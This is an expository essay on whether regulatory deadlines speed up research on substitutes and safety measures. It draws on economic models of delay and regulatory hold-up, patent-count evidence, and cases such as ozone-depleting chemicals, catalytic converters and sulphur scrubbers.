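# Whether regulatory deadlines bring forward research on substitutes and safety measures

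## What a regulatory deadline is and how its effect on research can be judged

A regulatory deadline is a date, fixed in law or treaty, by which firms must withdraw a product or meet a requirement. Legislators have set such dates for refrigerants, car exhaust, cosmetics tested on animals, communication equipment in coal mines and brakes on trains, and more recently for safety measures in artificial intelligence. They often set the date before anyone knows how to comply. Suppose a government announces that it will ban an industrial solvent in eight years, and nobody yet sells a substitute. The firms that make and use the solvent may start looking for one at once, or they may spend the first six years arguing that the deadline is too early. To judge whether the ban made a substitute arrive sooner, one has to know when it would have arrived without the ban, which nobody can observe.

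A phase-out is a scheduled reduction of a product or substance, usually to zero, so it amounts to a series of deadlines. A substitute is a product or process that replaces the one being phased out. A safety measure is a device, test or procedure that makes a product less dangerous without replacing it, such as a brake that stops a train when the driver fails to. Economists use "induced innovation" to mean invention directed by prices, market size or regulation towards whatever has become scarce, costly or compulsory. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, traces the idea to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that inventors tend to look for ways to save on expensive inputs. Later economists treated environmental rules as another expense that firms try to reduce through invention.

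A technology-forcing rule sets a requirement that firms cannot meet with the technology available at the time. Writers disagree about how far beyond that technology the requirement may go. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a review of American vehicle rules, reserves the term for limits that engineers have shown to be feasible in an experiment or pilot, but not yet in wide commercial use. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity, in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (1994), also includes bans and phase-outs for which no replacement is in sight. He describes the regulator in these cases as taking a "leap of faith" in industry's ingenuity.

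### Dates, taxes and rules that apply at once

A tax on the solvent would raise its cost from the first day, so firms would save money by using less. A firm that found no alternative could pay the tax and carry on, with no date by which it had to stop using the solvent. Under a ban with immediate effect, firms switch if a suitable substitute is already on sale, and stop the work that needs the solvent if none is. A rule that applies at once can hardly require more than what is already on sale. The National Research Council recounts that in the 1950s a legal opinion blocked a Los Angeles county supervisor who wanted emission controls on new cars, on the ground that the county could not require a device until a satisfactory one was on the market.

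A deadline eight years off, by contrast, costs a firm nothing today. Any effect it has before the date comes through what managers expect to happen then, so it depends largely on credibility, meaning how likely firms think the government is to enforce the deadline. Dugoua makes the same point about treaties, which don't bind factories until they become domestic law but can change investment as soon as they are signed if firms find them credible. The interval also gives firms time to work. Makers of air conditioners and refrigerators have design cycles of five years or more, according to Hart's (2018) survey of the research for policymakers, *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*

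Many economists prefer charges or tradable permits to bans. McGarity replies that the regulator must still decide how much pollution is acceptable, and he doubts that a firm with little cash and good political connections would simply close if it could not pay. Statistical studies do not clearly show that taxes encourage invention more than other rules do. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, cites two studies in which stricter non-market rules were associated with more environmental patents. Stricter market-based policies were associated with no increase in patents in one study and a decrease in the other. These are correlations, and the category of non-market rules is too broad to isolate the effect of a deadline.

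A deadline does not force invention by itself. The 1972 American water law gave factories five years to install better-than-average pollution controls and ten years to install the best. McGarity writes that factories met most of those standards by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe. The law spread good equipment widely but required little new technology.

### Three outcomes

People who call a deadline a success may mean that firms began research earlier than they otherwise would have, that the substitute or safety measure was in use by the deadline, or that it achieved the law's purpose. Any of these can happen without the others.

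Adoption without research is common. After Congress introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, many power plants complied by switching from high-sulphur eastern coal to low-sulphur coal from the western states. The industry as a whole met its limit, but Hart notes that the plants that switched neither invented nor installed anything new. A study that measured only compliance would have counted the regulation as a success, even though a study of invention would have found none at those plants.

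Research can also succeed when a deadline is postponed. A 1970 American law required a 90 per cent cut in the main exhaust pollutants from new cars by 1975. The government postponed the deadline, but catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically, still appeared in 1975, and improved ones followed in 1981. The industry did not meet the original deadline, but the law quite possibly advanced the technology, so an assessment of the law depends on which of these results it considers.

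The last gap, between a measure in place and a measure that works, is the easiest to overlook, because counting installed devices costs a regulator much less than checking them. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted, so the cars appeared to comply. A measure can also fail without fraud. In the early 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that many American drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars with catalytic converters because it was cheaper, or because they thought the engine ran better. Leaded petrol ruins converters, so those cars still had the devices but got little benefit from them.

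A substitute can fail by reintroducing the hazard it was meant to remove. When the EPA cancelled the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in the 1970s, it pointed to heptachlor and chlordane as replacements, but it soon moved to cancel those too.

### The missing comparison

The counterfactual is the research that firms would have done without a deadline, and when they would have done it. The case of the pesticide mirex shows how hard this can be to reconstruct. American authorities used mirex in the South against the imported fire ant, and by the mid-1970s it had turned up in the body fat of many residents. The only other registered product that killed the ants was chlordane, which also faced cancellation. Officials feared that the ants would spread unchecked. Lawyers for the EPA and for an environmental group predicted that companies would develop new ant killers if there were a market for them,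 and that no market would develop while the government handed out mirex free. The parties settled on a two-year phase-out. Four companies applied to register substitutes well before it ended, and fifteen years later, McGarity reports, the ants were still a nuisance but had not spread appreciably.

The deadline may well have prompted the four companies' research, but the supply of mirex was in doubt regardless of the settlement. Its only manufacturer had already decided to leave the pesticide business after a pollution disaster with a related chemical, and had sold the plant to the state of Mississippi for one dollar. Some state legislators were uneasy about owning it. Any firm following the ant problem could therefore see an opening for a substitute. McGarity does not say when the four companies began their research, and with a two-year phase-out, some of it could easily have come before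 the settlement.

Legislators and regulators also tend to set deadlines that they think industry can meet, and the statutes often require them to. The EPA explains that Congress authorised standards for new vehicles that cannot be met now but that present information shows to be achievable later. Conversely, the agency left the use of chlordane against termites legal because staff doubted that industry could soon produce an acceptable replacement. If regulators set deadlines where a solution is close and grant exemptions (permission to continue a restricted use because no acceptable alternative exists) where it is far off, solutions will tend to arrive on time even if the deadlines have no effect.

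The first targets of the 1987 ozone treaty raise this difficulty because they reflected what the chemical industry thought feasible. Dugoua gives a reasonable answer. Firms that expect to meet a target with enough research still have to do that research, and without the target they might never have paid for the years of testing a product needs. An achievable target can therefore still matter, but how much it matters has to be measured.

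Firms may also have already developed a solution and kept it secret. They know their own technology better than any regulator does, and in 1969 the US government sued the three big Detroit carmakers for colluding to suppress emission controls. A product that appears just after a law passes may therefore have been invented earlier. Dugoua tested for this using patents on 14 candidate replacements for the ozone-depleting chemicals. She reasons that firms holding back finished inventions would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, because secrets were hard to keep in that industry and a rival might file first. This would have produced a single spike in patents, but she found a gradual rise. The test is fair for finished inventions, but it would miss earlier, unfinished work that sped up the later research.

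Public alarm also makes a deadline's effect hard to judge, because it can push legislators towards a ban and firms towards research at the same time, without either causing the other. Dugoua compared chemicals used in consumer goods with those that were not, and patents on the two groups rose about as much. This counts against pressure from shoppers as the main cause, but it does less to rule out managers' fear of lawsuits or their reaction to news coverage.

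Causation can also run in reverse, from research to regulation. Popp (2019), in *Environmental policy and innovation*, a review of a decade of research, describes a study by Carrión-Flores and Innes of 127 American manufacturing industries between 1989 and 2004. The study found that new inventions led to stricter standards, and that the expectation of stricter standards led to more patents. If firms begin work when they first expect a law, comparing the years before and after its passage counts part of the law's effect in the earlier period and makes the effect look smaller than it was.

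### What a control group adds

A control group is a set of similar products that the rule does not cover. Other changes in the same years, such as in the economy or the general tendency to patent, should affect both groups, so the researcher attributes the difference between them to the rule. Dugoua took her controls from a list of 171 hazardous air pollutants with similar industrial uses and no connection to ozone. She dropped three that firms had proposed as replacements, and stopped her count of patents at 1992, before new rules on the control chemicals could begin to affect patenting. She also checked whether work on one group might have drawn effort away from the other, and found that about three quarters of the patent holders in the treated group had never patented in the control group.

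The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison used. Yearly patents on the 14 chemicals were 551 per cent higher after the treaty than before it. The rise was about 400 per cent when measured against the control chemicals, and about 135 per cent against a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of control chemicals built to resemble the 14 before 1987. The before-and-after figure covers more years, so the three are not strictly comparable. All three show an increase, but it would be unwise to quote any one of them alone.

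Even a very good control group of this kind measures the effect of the whole law, including its ban, penalties and deadline. To isolate the effect of the deadline, a researcher would want to compare similar places that set different deadlines for the same requirement, or to study a deadline that moved for reasons unrelated to the technology, but such cases are scarce.

### What the records can show

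Most studies of invention rely on a patent count, the number of patents on a technology by year of application. Firms usually apply early in a research project, so the count measures the amount of research and roughly dates it. Each patent also names the inventor and describes the invention, but it is not evidence that the invention was adopted. Popp notes that most patents have little commercial value, and firms patent new products more readily than new processes, so a safety procedure or a better way of running a test may not appear in the count.

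Patent counts also depend heavily on the search method. Popp describes work by Bruns and Kalthaus, who used the search methods of 51 papers on solar energy to produce 306 different counts of solar patents, the largest 243 times the smallest. When they reran two published studies with these counts, the policy effects kept their direction but varied in size. The year assigned to an invention is also partly a matter of convention. According to de Rassenfosse et al., counts can differ greatly depending on whether one uses the date of the first filing anywhere or the date of a particular application. This makes it harder to judge whether research began earlier.

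Scientific papers capture work that seldom leads to a patent, such as measurements of a chemical's toxicity, but they appear late, so Dugoua allowed three extra years for publication. Spending records are closer in time to a firm's decision to do the research, but they do not show whether the money produced anything, and private firms rarely publish figures detailed enough to identify a single project. Surveys capture process changes that patents miss. But the European Union's innovation survey counts any innovation with an environmental benefit, even an unintended one, so a positive answer does not link the work to a regulation.

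Internal documents are the best evidence of motive. A budget request or meeting minutes can show when a project started and whether the people who approved it had a deadline in mind. Outsiders seldom see such documents, and lawyers select the ones that come out in lawsuits. Firms' statements to regulators are a poor replacement. Hart compares rulemaking to a negotiation, in which industry gains if compliance looks expensive, regulators gain if the benefits look large, and both sides have reason to slant what they disclose.

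### Something to sell and something to pay for

All this applies to both substitutes and safety measures, but they give firms different reasons to do research. After a ban, customers still need to kill ants or keep food cold, so the firm with the best substitute can take over the old product's market. A safety measure usually adds to the cost of a product that sells well enough without it. If the harm falls on other people, the buyer gains little by paying extra for the measure. Popp argues that because nobody pays for the damage from pollution, the market for technology that reduces it stays small until policy enlarges it. This argument should also apply to safety measures that protect bystanders, but less well to those that protect the buyer, who may be willing to pay.

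The difference between substitutes and safety measures is one of degree, since a substitute that costs more than the original also needs regulation to create demand for it. Chemical makers began work on replacements for ozone-depleting gases in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they estimated that the new chemicals would cost two to five times as much and saw little sign of regulation. Conversely, a safety requirement can be profitable for an outside supplier. Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car-parts trade, introduced the catalytic converter while the Detroit carmakers stalled.

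Once the rule is in force, though, the rewards for researching substitutes and safety measures differ again. A better substitute wins customers from a worse one. But when customers buy a safety measure only because the law requires it, the cheapest version that passes inspection is usually enough, and a firm has little to gain from research to improve it further.

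## Why a deadline may lead firms to start research early or to wait

John Hicks observed that inventors economise on expensive inputs, which explains how a tax might steer research. A ban closes a market instead of raising a price, so it needs a slightly different explanation, such as the theory of directed technical change that the economist Daron Acemoglu developed around 2000. The theory treats research as an investment that goes where it will earn most, so inventors favour technologies whose products sell at high prices or to many buyers. While a cheap solvent is on sale, a substitute is likely to sell at a low price and to few buyers. After a ban, everyone who used the solvent needs something else and will pay more for it. A firm that expects a ban in eight years should therefore expect research on a substitute to earn more than it would without the ban, and because research takes time,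 the firm has to begin before the ban takes effect.

A deadline should increase research at some point before it arrives, but not necessarily soon after the announcement. A firm that intends to do the work may still gain by putting it off.

### Reasons to put research off

The simplest reason to wait is discounting, which means counting money spent or earned later as worth less than the same sum today. Suppose the research on the solvent takes five years and costs 40 million dollars, paid at the start. A firm that discounts at 10 per cent a year can wait three years and still finish on time, which reduces the cost in today's money to about 30 million dollars. A firm that is sure of its timetable will wait as long as it safely can, but one that is unsure how long the research will take will start earlier, because an overrun could leave it with nothing to sell.

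Uncertainty about the return on the research, by contrast, gives firms a reason to wait. *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not* (Glazer and Lave, 1994) gives an example of an investment that costs 100 and returns either 80 or 140, with equal probability. Investing at once yields an expected profit of 10. An investor who first waits to learn the outcome can decline in the bad case and earn 40 in the good one, for an expected profit of 20. Economists call the gain from waiting an option value. It arises when the investor cannot recover the money, learns more as time passes and can still invest later.

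The same numbers apply to a deadline if the return is 140 when the government enforces the ban and 80 when it relents. If the government announces that it will review the deadline in two years, firms have a reason to wait for the review before starting research. But a firm that starts late may lose customers to one that started early. In the example, waiting becomes the worse choice if the late start cuts the return under enforcement from 140 to below 120. The investor then earns less than 20 half the time, or less than 10 on average, which is less than it would earn by starting at once.

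Buyers can have the same reason to wait. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005), a survey of economic theory, describes a model by van Soest and Bulte in which a firm rationally turns down a profitable new technology because it expects a better one soon. In a companion paper, van Soest found that firms tended to postpone adoption more when environmental policy was stricter, which surprised Requate. Both papers are about buying technology, but a supplier also has less reason to do research when its customers are waiting.

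### Fuel economy standards and petrol prices

In Glazer and Lave's account, the option to wait explains why a rule might work where a price does not. In 1975 the US Congress required carmakers to raise the average fuel economy of their new cars in steps, to 27.5 miles per gallon by the mid-1980s. The industry average rose from 15.8 miles per gallon in 1975 to 26.3 in 1985, and stayed up after petrol prices fell. Many economists would have preferred a petrol tax, reasoning that expensive petrol makes drivers want efficient cars, and that manufacturers foresee this and build them.

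Glazer and Lave doubt each step. Drivers do not know whether a high price will last, and a tax does not remove this uncertainty, because a later Congress can repeal it. Drivers also seem to undervalue future savings. Glazer and Lave cite Kahn, who found that an extra 1,000 dollars a year in running costs reduced the price of a used car by only 370 to 500 dollars. Manufacturers unsure of demand have reason to delay expensive retooling. Their managers may also wait for one another, since a manager who fails alone looks worse than one who fails with the whole industry. A standard that covers every manufacturer addresses this last problem and limits how long any of them can wait. Once a firm has retooled, it is unlikely to undo the work even if the government repeals the standard.

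Researchers disagree about how much the standards contributed. Crandall and colleagues credited oil prices and thought the standards irrelevant, while Greene estimated that the standards mattered at least twice as much as prices. The argument about retooling explains why an improvement would outlast a repeal, but it has a gap, because a firm that has not yet retooled can hope for repeal of a standard just as it can for repeal of a tax. The government relaxed the fuel standards three times between 1985 and 1988.

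*Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, by D'Amato and Dijkstra, compares emission quotas with emission taxes for a single firm whose cost of using a cleaner technology the government does not know. Quotas give the firm a stronger incentive to invest than taxes if the government fixes its policy before the firm invests, but a weaker one if it sets the policy afterwards. An emission quota is not a deadline, but the result suggests that a fixed requirement encourages investment more than a tax does only when firms believe the government will keep to it.

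### The temptation to relent

Firms often have good reason to doubt a deadline. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best policy to carry out later. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain declares that it will never pay for flood protection. If people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes worthwhile, and people who foresee this build. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent.

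When a legislature sets a deadline, a firm commitment to enforce it encourages research. But if the deadline arrives and nobody has a substitute, enforcing the ban would close factories or empty shelves, so postponing it looks less harmful. Firms that foresee this may decide not to invest, a problem called regulatory hold-up.

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled how an industry responds to a technology-forcing rule. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises the model's assumptions: the industry decides on its research as a single body, and the regulator can neither commit to a standard in advance nor tell how much the industry can invent. Under these conditions the industry does too little research. A regulator who sees slow progress cannot be sure whether the problem is hard or the industry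 is not trying, so the industry can get a weaker standard later by holding back.

*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) presents a model in which hold-up does not depend on hidden information. Several identical firms can each install a cleaner technology at a fixed cost, and a firm that does not install it can reduce pollution only by producing less. Gersbach and Glazer assume that society values even the last unit of output more than it dislikes the pollution, so the regulator will never force an unprepared firm to cut back. Knowing this, no firm invests, and an emissions tax may not solve the problem. Tradable permits solve it if there are at least two firms, presumably because a firm that has not invested can keep producing by buying permits from one that has, so the regulator can enforce the policy without losing the output. Requate calls the assumption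 about output "most unusual", and it seems too strong for many products, though it is more plausible for a product such as a medicine with no alternative.

A regulator may be able to make a credible threat without promising certain enforcement. In *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1996) study a government that can't credibly threaten immediate regulation because it would be too costly. In their solution, the government threatens to impose a stricter standard with some probability, and lowers that probability as firms reach set stages of development. This gives firms a reason to make progress without giving the government a reason to abandon the scheme halfway.

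### A game with two firms

A game with invented numbers shows how these motives interact. Two firms make a machine that sometimes injures bystanders, and a law sets a date by which every machine must have a safety measure that does not yet exist. Either firm can develop one at a cost of 40. If neither does, the regulator postpones the deadline and both get 0. If only one does, the regulator enforces the law. The prepared firm gains 30 in sales from its rival and ends with −10, while the unprepared firm loses 100. If both develop the measure, neither takes sales from the other and each ends with −40.

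| Firm A's choice | Firm B develops | Firm B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop | A: −40, B: −40 | A: −10, B: −100 |
| Wait | A: −100, B: −10 | A: 0, B: 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change on its own. The firms are in equilibrium if both wait, because a firm that developed the measure alone would get −10 instead of 0. They are also in equilibrium if both develop it, because a firm that stopped would get −100 instead of −40. The same law and costs can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

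The firms prefer the outcome in which both wait, but each will wait only if it thinks its rival is unlikely to be developing the measure. If a firm puts the probability that its rival is developing it at *p*, its expected payoff is −10 − 30*p* from developing and −100*p* from waiting, so developing is better once *p* exceeds one in seven. A rumour about a rival's laboratory might be enough to raise *p* above that level, so firms that want a postponement have reason to reassure one another that none of them is developing the measure.

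Suppose now that the regulator enforces the deadline with probability *q* even if nobody is ready, and that an unprepared firm again loses 100. If both firms wait, each expects −100*q*. A firm that develops the measure alone still gets −10, so it will stop waiting once *q* exceeds 0.1. Above that level, developing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Firms would therefore start the research even if they expected the regulator to postpone the deadline 85 times out of 100.

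The threshold is so low because the prepared firm takes 30 from its rival. A firm with no rival would compare a cost of 40 with an expected loss of 100*q*, so it would develop the measure only if *q* exceeded 0.4. Two firms acting together would have the same threshold, since they would compare a joint cost of 80 with a joint expected loss of 200*q*. Competition can therefore lead firms to develop the measure even when they have considerable doubt that the regulator will enforce the deadline.

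### Innovating to raise rivals' costs

Puller examines this effect of competition in a fuller model. A regulator announces a standard, and firms then do research to lower the cost of meeting it. After seeing the results, the regulator sets the standard that is best for society, and the firms compete for customers. The model assumes that everyone knows all the costs and that research reliably produces the cost reduction a firm pays for.

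In this model, a firm's innovation leads the regulator to tighten the standard. The tighter standard raises the firm's own costs, which discourages innovation (economists call this the ratchet effect), but it also raises competitors' costs, which encourages innovation. A monopolist faces only the first effect. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does 0.12 units of innovation if the regulator keeps to the announced standard. If the regulator is free to revise the standard, the monopolist does none, and the required cut in pollution per unit of output falls from 90 to 77 per cent. With two equal competitors, freedom to revise reduces each firm's innovation only from 0.10 to 0.08 and the required cut from 98 to 97 per cent. The competitors keep innovating because a firm that held back could be hurt by a standard that its rival's innovation brought about.

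A regulator that is free to revise its standard can prompt more innovation than one that commits to it, if compliance is moderately more expensive for one firm than for the other. The low-cost firm then innovates heavily to get a standard that drives its competitor out of the market. If the cost difference is smaller, the low-cost firm has almost no reason to innovate this way, because the regulator weakens the standard to protect competition. If the difference is very large, the regulator does not regulate at all. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the functions and numbers he chose, so they show what is possible but do not predict what a particular industry will do.

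The advantage also shrinks or disappears if competitors can copy the invention. In the two-firm example, innovation falls from 0.08 units to 0.02 when 60 per cent of each firm's technology spills over to the other, and to zero at 80 per cent. In the safety game, copying would reduce the prepared firm's gain of 30. If that gain fell to 10, the regulator would have to enforce with a probability above 0.3 to break the joint wait.

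Puller's best-documented example is the oil company Unocal, which began research on cleaner petrol in the late 1980s and filed for a patent in December 1990. In June 1991 it showed California's air regulator results suggesting that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply. Unocal's research helped to shape the petrol standard that the regulator adopted that November. The standard overlapped with the patent application, which Unocal had not mentioned to the regulator. In January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, the company announced that it would collect royalties, and courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

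### Inventors outside the industry

In the models so far, the firms that must comply also do the research, but in practice outsiders often do it. Requate cites a study by Lanjouw and Mody in which the machinery industry developed 81 per cent of inventions for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5 per cent of them. For water treatment the figures were 83 and 2 per cent.

If the safety game includes such a supplier, the supplier can develop the measure for 40 and sell it to the two firms for 30 each, making a profit of 20. It has no older product to protect and gains nothing from postponement. If the firms wait, the supplier develops the measure, the regulator sees that one exists and enforces the law, and the firms buy it because 30 is less than either the cost of developing their own or the loss from having none. The firms can therefore no longer get a postponement by both waiting. They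 might still both develop their own measures. The supplier would then have no customers and would stay out, but the research would still happen.

The supplier depends heavily on enforcement once the measure is ready. If it thinks the regulator might still relent then, it expects to earn 60 times the probability of enforcement, so that probability must exceed two thirds to cover its cost of 40. The regulated firms risk losing 100 if they are caught unprepared, while the supplier risks only its investment and can avoid that risk by staying out. Doubts about enforcement may therefore discourage the supplier well before they would discourage its customers.

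Governments can also be tempted to take back the reward for successful research. Laffont and Tirole (1996), in *Pollution permits and environmental innovation*, assume a single potential inventor who may discover a device that eliminates pollution and costs nothing to install. A patent protects the device from imitation. The government sells pollution permits and sets their price after learning whether the device exists. If it does, the government wants everyone to use it as cheaply as possible, so it sets the permit price at zero. The inventor has to match that price and earns nothing. Expecting this, the inventor does no research, despite the patent.

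This result depends on the government setting its permit price before the inventor sets a price. If they set their prices at the same time, the inventor can sometimes keep the full monopoly price. Laffont and Tirole consider it more realistic for the government to go first, because it can promise cheap permits and attach a stiff penalty to breaking the promise. An exemption can have the same effect as a free permit, though few governments would set out to ruin an inventor. If users of a banned solvent get permission to keep using it, the inventor of a substitute has to compete with the old product again.

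Laffont and Tirole then consider a government that sells a fixed number of permits in advance and promises to issue no more. The inventor now does some research, though less than would be best for society. The permits also remain valid after the invention, so pollution is as high as it would have been without the invention. Options to pollute later at a set price work better, because holders will leave them unused if the new device is cheaper. By the same logic, firms should stop using an exemption that carries a fee when a cheaper substitute arrives, whereas a free exemption of fixed length gives them no reason to switch before it expires.

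In *Timing and Commitment of Environmental Policy, Adoption of New Technology*, Requate models when a government should set its environmental tax. One research firm sells a cleaner technology to many polluting firms with different costs, and its research effort determines the chance of success. The government can set a single tax rate before the research begins, announce in advance one rate for success and another for failure, wait for the research result, or wait until it has seen how many firms adopt the technology. Announcing the two rates in advance gives the best outcome. The equivalent for a deadline would be a law that states beforehand what will happen on the date if a substitute exists and what will happen if none does. Requate concludes in a survey that commitment matters little for adoption when many small firms compete, but that it encourages research when the inventor has market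 power.

### Predictions for the cases

Researchers can test these models' predictions against real deadlines. All of the models assume that the invention works, so they help explain whether firms begin research but offer little insight into whether the resulting safety measure will protect anyone.

If a deadline's credibility matters, research should respond to news about enforcement as well as to the law. It should speed up when a court or minister refuses a postponement and slow down when firms learn that one is likely. The response may also be abrupt. In the safety game, joint waiting continues when the chance of enforcement rises from 2 to 8 per cent but ends when it reaches 12 per cent.

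Hold-up should be most common where one firm dominates or where competitors pool their research. Puller notes that a joint research venture can become a way to suppress innovation if its members do no research of their own. Where firms compete in research, the leader will probably want to keep the deadline or even bring it forward, while firms that are behind will probably ask for more time. A leader whose invention is easy to copy has less reason to want the deadline kept or brought forward.

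Outside suppliers may develop a substitute or safety measure even while the regulated industry insists that none is possible. If the deadline is postponed, small suppliers with no other business are likely to give up first, and they may not return for the next deadline.

If the lead time, meaning the interval between the law and its deadline, is shorter than the research takes, nobody can comply and the regulator will almost certainly relent. Once the lead time is long enough, extra years should mostly delay the start of work, unless firms are unsure how long the research will take or hope to beat a rival. Intermediate deadlines that require some progress should bring research forward more than a single distant deadline does. A scheduled review should delay research until the review is over.

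Exemptions should weaken research in proportion to how much of the loss they remove. If an exemption spares unprepared firms half of the 100 they would lose in the safety game, the chance of enforcement needed to end joint waiting doubles to 0.2. If it spares them more than 60, a firm no longer has reason to develop the measure even when its rival does, because it would lose less than 40 by waiting. The effect also depends heavily on when the exemption ends. If it lapses as soon as anyone offers an acceptable alternative, an outside supplier can still expect a market, but the firms holding the exemption have reason to argue that the supplier's product is not acceptable.

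## What patent studies show about regulation and invention

Economists who count patents have mostly asked whether inventors patent more when pollution becomes more expensive or the rules become stricter. This question is broader than the theory of deadlines, which makes predictions about timing.

Researchers can measure how strict regulation is by what firms spend on complying. In 1997 Jaffe and Palmer compared American manufacturing industries over time and found that those with rising compliance costs later spent more on research but did not clearly patent more. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, contrast this with Lanjouw and Mody's finding that patents followed compliance spending by about two years. Taylor and colleagues criticise Jaffe and Palmer for looking for patents in the regulated industries, though equipment suppliers do much of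 the inventing. They also criticise Lanjouw and Mody's search for industrial air-pollution patents, which missed almost 94 per cent of the sulphur patents that Taylor and colleagues later found. Compliance spending is also an awkward measure of strictness, because an industry that invents a cheap way to comply will spend less and appear to face laxer rules.

Studies of prices agree more closely. In 2002 Popp showed that higher energy prices in the United States led to more patents on energy-saving technology. The inventors he studied all faced much the same prices, so he had no unaffected group to compare them with. Aghion and co-authors (2016) covered many countries and found that high fuel prices steered car patents towards cleaner technology. They had to infer each firm's exposure to a country's prices from where it had filed earlier patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared firms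 in the European Union's carbon market with similar firms outside it, which was possible because the market covers only installations above a certain size. They estimated that the market raised low-carbon patenting among the regulated firms by as much as 10 per cent. Their comparison is more convincing than a before-and-after one, though the largest polluters have no close match outside the market.

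Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025) point out in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* that researchers have studied prices, taxes and permits far more than other rules, although governments increasingly rely on those other rules.

### Sulphur scrubbers

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust. London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, but American utilities adopted them only around 1970. Taylor and colleagues traced 2,681 American patents on sulphur control up to 1997. Inventors filed no more than about four a year until the late 1960s, although the federal government had been funding research since 1955. After Congress provided for national air-quality standards in 1970, inventors filed at least 76 every year.

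A narrower count, based on keywords in patent abstracts, peaks in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. Most of these years fall close to new laws or standards, but 1988 does not. The Senate had tried and failed to pass a stricter law in 1987, and experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors had been preparing for it, expecting Congress to require cheap scrubbers of moderate efficiency on existing power stations. This is good evidence that firms will start research because they expect a rule. But the law Congress passed in 1990 favoured other ways of complying, and the expected market for the cheap scrubbers disappeared.

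A new standard can also end a line of research. In 1979 the EPA required new coal-burning plants to remove 70 to 90 per cent of their sulphur. Commercial methods of cleaning coal before burning it removed less than 30 per cent, and patents on those methods fell steeply.

To test the pattern, Taylor and colleagues marked the years in which they thought inventors were responding to a law or to the failed bill of 1987. Those years accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the narrower patent count and 39 per cent in the broader one, where public research spending accounted for only 4 per cent. The method is somewhat biased towards finding an effect of regulation, since the researchers chose the response years themselves and had no control group. Patents also understate the contribution of public research, such as the government-funded test plant at Shawnee that was central to developing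 the scrubbers now used around the world.

These counts show only when inventors were active. To examine what their inventions achieved, Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, linked patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers at American power stations.

Under the 1977 law, most new coal plants needed a scrubber that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, or 70 per cent if their emissions were already low. Congress wanted to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, so it made it harder for utilities to comply just by buying cleaner coal. A utility gained from a scrubber that was cheaper to run, but not from one that removed 95 per cent instead of 90. The 1990 law repealed this requirement and created the permit market, which opened in 1995. A utility then needed a permit for every ton it emitted, so removing an extra ton left it with a permit to sell.

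To estimate how much usable knowledge existed when each scrubber went into service, Popp added up past patents, giving each a weight that depended on its age. If *s* is the number of years since the patent office granted the patent, the weight in his main calculation is

e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1)))

The first factor shrinks as the invention becomes obsolete, and the second grows as engineers learn about it. A patent's weight is 0.22 in its first year, peaks at 0.48 after four years and falls to about 0.13 after twenty. Popp then estimated how this stock of knowledge affected a scrubber's removal rate and running costs, allowing for other influences such as coal prices and the rules each plant faced. The table gives the estimated effect of one patent on one scrubber, four years after the grant.

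| Patents from | Average patents a year | Change in removal rate | Saving in yearly running costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the permit law | 71 to 75 | 0.0003 percentage points | $4,077 |
| After the permit law | 66 | 0.024 percentage points | $6,445 |

The earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly any better at removing sulphur, while the later ones improved both running costs and removal. A year's worth of patents from the 1990s raised the removal rate by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for earlier patents. The scrubbers that utilities bought also became more effective. Of those covered by the 90 per cent requirement, 44 per cent were rated at exactly 90, whereas 73 per cent of the permit-era group were rated at 95 or more.

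So there were fewer patents, but they did more to reduce pollution. The number fell partly because utilities had less need for scrubbers. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the West, and switching fuels accounted for about 55 per cent of the reductions made in 1995. Permits also sold for around 100 dollars a ton, when forecasters had expected 250 to 350, so removing an extra ton earned less than inventors might have hoped. But those who stayed in the field now had a reason to make scrubbers remove more sulphur.

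Taylor and colleagues give the older rules much more credit. By 1989 the best wet scrubbers could already remove 95 per cent of the sulphur. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved over about twenty years, mostly before 1990. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if American utilities bought scrubbers that met the rule while manufacturers were learning to build better ones. The permit market would then have given utilities a reason to buy the better scrubbers that were already available.

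Popp tested this possibility by changing the weights so that a patent had its greatest effect 17 years after the grant, making inventions of the late 1970s count most in the mid-1990s. The older patents still had almost no effect on removal. The test helps but doesn't settle the matter, because his calculation gives all scrubbers installed in the same year the same stock of knowledge, and only 26 of the 180 belong to the permit-era group. This makes it hard to separate the effect of new inventions from that of a new willingness to buy good equipment. His finding that the mandate rewarded cheaper scrubbers is more secure than his finding that it did not produce better ones.

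Patents also miss much of what operators learned. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities later hired chemical engineers and trained specialist operators. Taylor and colleagues found that the cost of running wet limestone scrubbers fell by 17 per cent each time the total electricity generated with them doubled. Some of that saving came from better staffing, which utilities would not patent.

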